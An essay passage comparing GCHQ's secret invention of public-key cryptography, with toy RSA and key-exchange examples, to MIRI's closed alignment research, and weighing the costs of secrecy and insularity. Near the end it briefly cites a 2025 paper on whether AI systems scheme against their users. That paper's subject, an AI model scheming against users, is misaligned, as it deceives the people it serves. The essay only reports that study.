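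James Ellis, like everyone around him, thought this was obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which proposed that the person receiving a phone call add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtract the same noise at his own end. The receiver needed no key from the caller because he took part in the encryption. Lying in bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. Within minutes he had proved that it could, though his method used tables of numbers far too large for anyone to build. He wrote it up in a secret report in January 1970.

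For three years nobody at GCHQ could make the idea practical. Clifford Cocks, who had just abandoned a doctorate in number theory, joined in 1973 and heard about the problem from his mentor. He worked out a solution at home that evening, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. In his scheme:

1. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and announces their product N.
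2. The sender raises the message M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, C.
3. The receiver finds a number d such that d × N is one more than a multiple of (P − 1)(Q − 1). Raising C to the power d and dividing by N leaves M as the remainder.

If P is 5 and Q is 7, then N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver's d is 11, because 11 × 35 is 385, which is one more than 16 × 24. Raising 18 to the power 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows N but not its factors cannot easily find d. Factorising 35 is easy, but factorising N becomes very hard when the primes are large enough.

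A couple of months later Malcolm Williamson, another recent arrival, found a different method, which he later simplified. In the simplified version, two people publicly agree on a number x and a modulus q. One secretly chooses a and sends the remainder when x^a is divided by q, and the other secretly chooses b and sends the remainder for x^b. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both then have the remainder for x^(ab), which they can use as a key.

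| | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on factorising | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

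These are multiples by any reasonable standard. Cocks's method is a special case of the public one, known as RSA after its three authors. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. GCHQ announced its claim only in 1997. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that the historian of mathematics Judith Field was unhappy that GCHQ had released web versions instead of original documents. GCHQ's director later published facsimiles of two of Ellis's 1970 papers in the printed version of a speech, *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016). Diffie accepts that Ellis had the idea first.

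GCHQ kept its discoveries secret, so, like Cavendish's unpublished results, they did not affect when others made the same ones. Working independently, outsiders took about six years to match Ellis's idea and three and a half to match Cocks's method. GCHQ could have brought public-key cryptography forward by that much if it had published.

### What secrecy cost GCHQ

The loss in those years was probably smaller than it sounds. GCHQ considered using Cocks's method but decided it was too expensive, and Cocks still thinks that was correct given the computers of the time. Campbell quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who asked whether GCHQ's secrecy had delayed the end of the Cold War. Campbell's evidence is that the method later helped to verify arms treaties. An American designer of verification systems first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once.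 By 1986, monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. This shows that the idea was valuable to people whom secrecy had kept from hearing of it. It is thin evidence that secrecy prolonged the Cold War, because the war's end had many other causes and GCHQ is not known to have had digital signatures to share.

GCHQ also got little from its own discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance. An army distributes keys and establishes trust through its chain of command, so soldiers rarely need to exchange messages with strangers or prove their identity to them. Schneier goes too far in claiming that GCHQ did not see the method as a way to manage keys, since Ellis's account begins with that problem. But he is persuasive about signatures, which matter most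 between people with no earlier connection.

Secrecy also kept out expert criticism. Williamson (1976) wrote in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he had no proof that his method was secure. He wrote that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory and that he did not understand computational complexity well enough. Cook and Levin had published the central results in complexity theory a few years earlier, and an academic could have asked almost anyone working in the field.

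The case does support Soares's second premise. Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university, because people there would bring a half-baked idea to a seminar without worrying about who got the credit. But the agency's long wait for a practical method had more to do with who knew about the problem. *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* reports that Cocks and Williamson each took less than an hour to find a method once they heard of Ellis's idea. Both were still students when Ellis wrote his report. If he had published it, number theorists everywhere could have tried the problem in 1970.

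### How close are the others?

GCHQ's secret lasted a few years, and how much a secret protects depends on how long it lasts. In the waiting-time model, outsiders who find a withheld result at a rate of 50 per cent a year take two years on average. During that time, secrecy keeps the result from people who might use it well as well as from those who might misuse it. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, the average delay is 50 years. Secrecy therefore protects most when nobody else is close to finding the result, but withholding it then also harms the field most.

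Defending closed teams with the lone-genius account creates a difficulty. If MIRI's researchers were so exceptional that nobody else would soon have had their ideas, secrecy would have worked, but alignment researchers elsewhere might have waited decades for those ideas. Secrecy would have done the field little harm if others were about to reach the same ideas independently, but it would also have achieved little.

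A defender of secrecy can reply that capability researchers may take longer than safety researchers to reach the same idea. Suppose that alignment researchers outside MIRI would find it in two years, because they share MIRI's questions, and capability researchers would find it in 20. Secrecy could then keep the idea from capability researchers for 20 years while delaying other alignment researchers by only two. This works only if those alignment researchers also keep the idea secret when they find it. If they publish, everyone has it after two years.

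Capability researchers could also be closer to the idea than alignment researchers are. If they find it in 2 years and their employer keeps it private, alignment researchers elsewhere may wait up to 18 more years for it. Secrecy then does more harm than good, because the people it was meant to stop have the idea long before the people who could have made it safe.

In 2018 Soares could reasonably believe that capability researchers were far from making the same discoveries, since hardly any of them were interested in logical induction. But there may be few alignment researchers close to making them either. The forum post *PSA* observes that little work, even within AI safety, is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. Both changes make the bad bargain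 more likely than it seemed in 2018.

MIRI also wanted to keep the option of sharing results with selected groups. This is probably the best version of the policy, because it would reduce the harm to alignment without making the results public. But MIRI would have to know in advance who could use a result, and nobody in 1970 could have picked out the two students who would solve Ellis's problem.

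The later post *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more pessimistic than Soares was in 2018. It argues that most research that helps people aim AI systems probably also helps make them more capable, and that the gain in capability would come far sooner than the ability to aim them. If so, more alignment results would be worth keeping secret. But even a successful closed team would eventually have to share its results with the people building AI, and doing so would carry the same risk of advancing capabilities first.

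### "Largely failed"

MIRI (2020) announced in its end-of-year update that the research it had started in 2017 had "largely failed", in Soares's words. The research had mainly aimed to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. A year earlier, MIRI had described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. By 2020, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make the research their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research. In 2023, MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over research because it had concluded that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time.

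Soares could not say whether the project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was too difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, although a lack of outside criticism could have contributed to bad execution or let a flawed theory go unnoticed.

We can learn very little about a strategy from one failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed team has a 10 per cent chance of success if closed research is a good strategy for such problems and a 2 per cent chance if it is a bad one. The team then has a 90 per cent chance of failing in the first case and a 98 per cent chance in the second. If we initially thought the two cases equally likely, a failure should lower our probability that the strategy is good only from 50 to 48 per cent. If no strategy could have solved the problem at the time, the failure is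 not evidence for or against secrecy.

No group worked on the same problem in the open, so there was nothing to compare the secret project with. MIRI did publish other work in those years. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI's leaders considered these their most interesting public work of 2020. But the people and questions were different from those in the secret project, so this progress doesn't show how that project would have fared in public.

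MIRI announced the failure without the technical details, so outsiders could not judge which of Soares's explanations was right or avoid the same mistakes. When MIRI listed the policy's drawbacks in 2018, it included the useful results that others would miss, but not the lessons from failures. A record of what had not worked might have been almost as valuable as those results.

The update offers some further support for seclusion. During the pandemic, many of the researchers moved to quieter places and lived and worked together. MIRI reported that research felt faster, with more experiments on the questions that mattered most and more changes of direction, the largest being the decision to give up the 2017 programme. Recognising a failure quickly is a benefit, but it probably came from living together and did not require keeping results secret.

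### Do alignment researchers stack?

Soares later gave another reason to doubt that a bigger or more open field would progress faster. He argued that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. In his view, each new researcher with a strong vision pursues a new direction. Yudkowsky's work does little to help that of Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher formerly at OpenAI, and adding John Wentworth speeds up neither of them. Assistants might double one leader's speed, but Soares had tried several ways to get leaders to work together and failed.

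He illustrated the worry with a simple model in which every vision succeeds after exactly 30 years of study, so a hundred visionaries take as long as one. Critics objected that research times vary. If each approach takes 30 years on average and success comes at random, as in the waiting-time model, then n independent approaches produce the first success after an average of 30/n years. Ten visionaries would need three years on average, the same as if their work had added up perfectly.

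The truth is likely to lie in between. Suppose that every approach needs at least 10 years of groundwork, followed by a random wait that averages 20. The average time to the first success is then

10 + 20/n years

Suppose a problem would take one visionary 30 years, and 10 of those years are work that has to happen in sequence. If the rest can be divided evenly, four visionaries would take 15 years and twenty would take 11. Adding people helps a great deal at first, but no number of them can bring the time below 10 years. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

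If researchers can't readily combine their efforts, keeping research closed seems to lose less, since other leaders would not have used the results anyway. But Soares also suggested that the workable paths might be visible only to people who grew up with earlier partial successes and failures, as he thought had often happened in mathematics and physics. In that case, the next generation would have to repeat a closed team's groundwork. Some of his critics similarly argued that even failed approaches help newcomers understand the problem. Others attributed the difficulty of combining efforts to the field's culture, because authors in academic journals are expected to build on earlier work, whereas people on online forums are rewarded for inventing their own frameworks.

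History partly supports Soares. Turing and Church probably would not have gone faster by working together in 1935, because Turing's contribution depended on his different approach to the problem. But once both had published their definitions, the proof that the two were equivalent strengthened the case for each. Pearl and the Pittsburgh group had different aims but still used each other's work.

### Can a small team know that it is right?

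Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has criticised small-team plans for years. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he argues that what he describes as MIRI's plan of around 2013, to build a safe, world-altering AI, was a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team was unlikely to find every hidden safety problem in time, so it could never have been confident enough to switch the system on. A cautious team would therefore have left it off, making the project pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. He also objects that the plan relied on new and disputed philosophy, and that it would have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai adds that the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

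Dai had made a related argument in 2013. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he asked how a small team could expect to find complete and correct solutions to a range of philosophical problems when past attempts to solve even one had usually fallen short.

One defender doubted that the plan had done much to speed up that race. The defender agreed that Dai's other objections were serious but thought they would apply to almost any project to build superintelligence, including a large international one, which would also miss hidden problems and put some people in a position to seize power. The defender therefore thought the plan should be compared with the alternatives, and that MIRI might have been the least bad choice if someone was going to build the technology anyway. Others doubted that such a plan had ever been MIRI's main strategy. They said MIRI had mostly tried to make technical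 progress, build a public field and improve the judgement of decision-makers, with a more secretive period of four or five years. Other commenters then cited statements by Yudkowsky from 2001 that support Dai's description.

The reply about alternatives is fair when it comes to building AI, but it doesn't address Dai's point about confidence, which also applies to conceptual research. A small team can check its own mathematics, as Church's students did when they found his logic inconsistent. Deciding whether a definition captures the right idea is harder. Church's circle was satisfied with its definition of computability, but Gödel wasn't satisfied until Turing, an outsider, proposed his own. MIRI was looking for definitions of "optimisation" and "agent", and a team with the same taste in foundations may also have the same blind spots.

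*How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* argues that if a small group can solve the relevant problems in a few decades, a large part of the AI research community, if mobilised, could probably solve them in a fraction of that time. Soares would answer that the work does not divide up so easily. Both sides accept that more people would help somewhat. Another advantage of a large community is that it includes people who disagree with the founders.

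### Open publication, few readers

By the end of 2025, conceptual alignment researchers were publishing far more freely than MIRI had in 2018. Transformer reported at the time that many safety researchers posted their work on preprint servers or LessWrong, where anyone can read it for free and discussion starts within hours. Critics now complain less about secrecy than about insularity. The researchers and their funders live mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often know each other socially and depend on a small circle of donors. Transformer argues that this allows a few ideas to dominate and leads people to mistake groupthink for truth. The complaint about rediscovered methods in interpretability is one example.

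A 2025 paper on whether AI systems scheme against their users compares research on that question with attempts fifty years earlier to teach language to apes, in which researchers who hoped for a particular result read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously but warns that a small set of overlapping authors, who mostly share the same expectations, have written most of the studies.

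David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in mainstream venues. They said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, were too busy, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer, which Ellis's colleagues could also have given in 1970, is the most worrying because the researchers who give it are assuming they already know who could help.

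There are also good reasons to work in small, closed teams. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently assembled the team Dovetail, told Transformer that he finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers give the papers they are reviewing to ChatGPT. Journals would therefore add delay without always providing good criticism.

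Publishing on a forum avoids the main fault of MIRI's policy, since strangers can find the work and use it. But the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only once existing members trust them, even if they work on alignment professionally. Krueger has also warned that some claims popular on LessWrong lead established academics to dismiss the people there as overconfident amateurs. As a result, a statistician who could improve a published definition may never read it.
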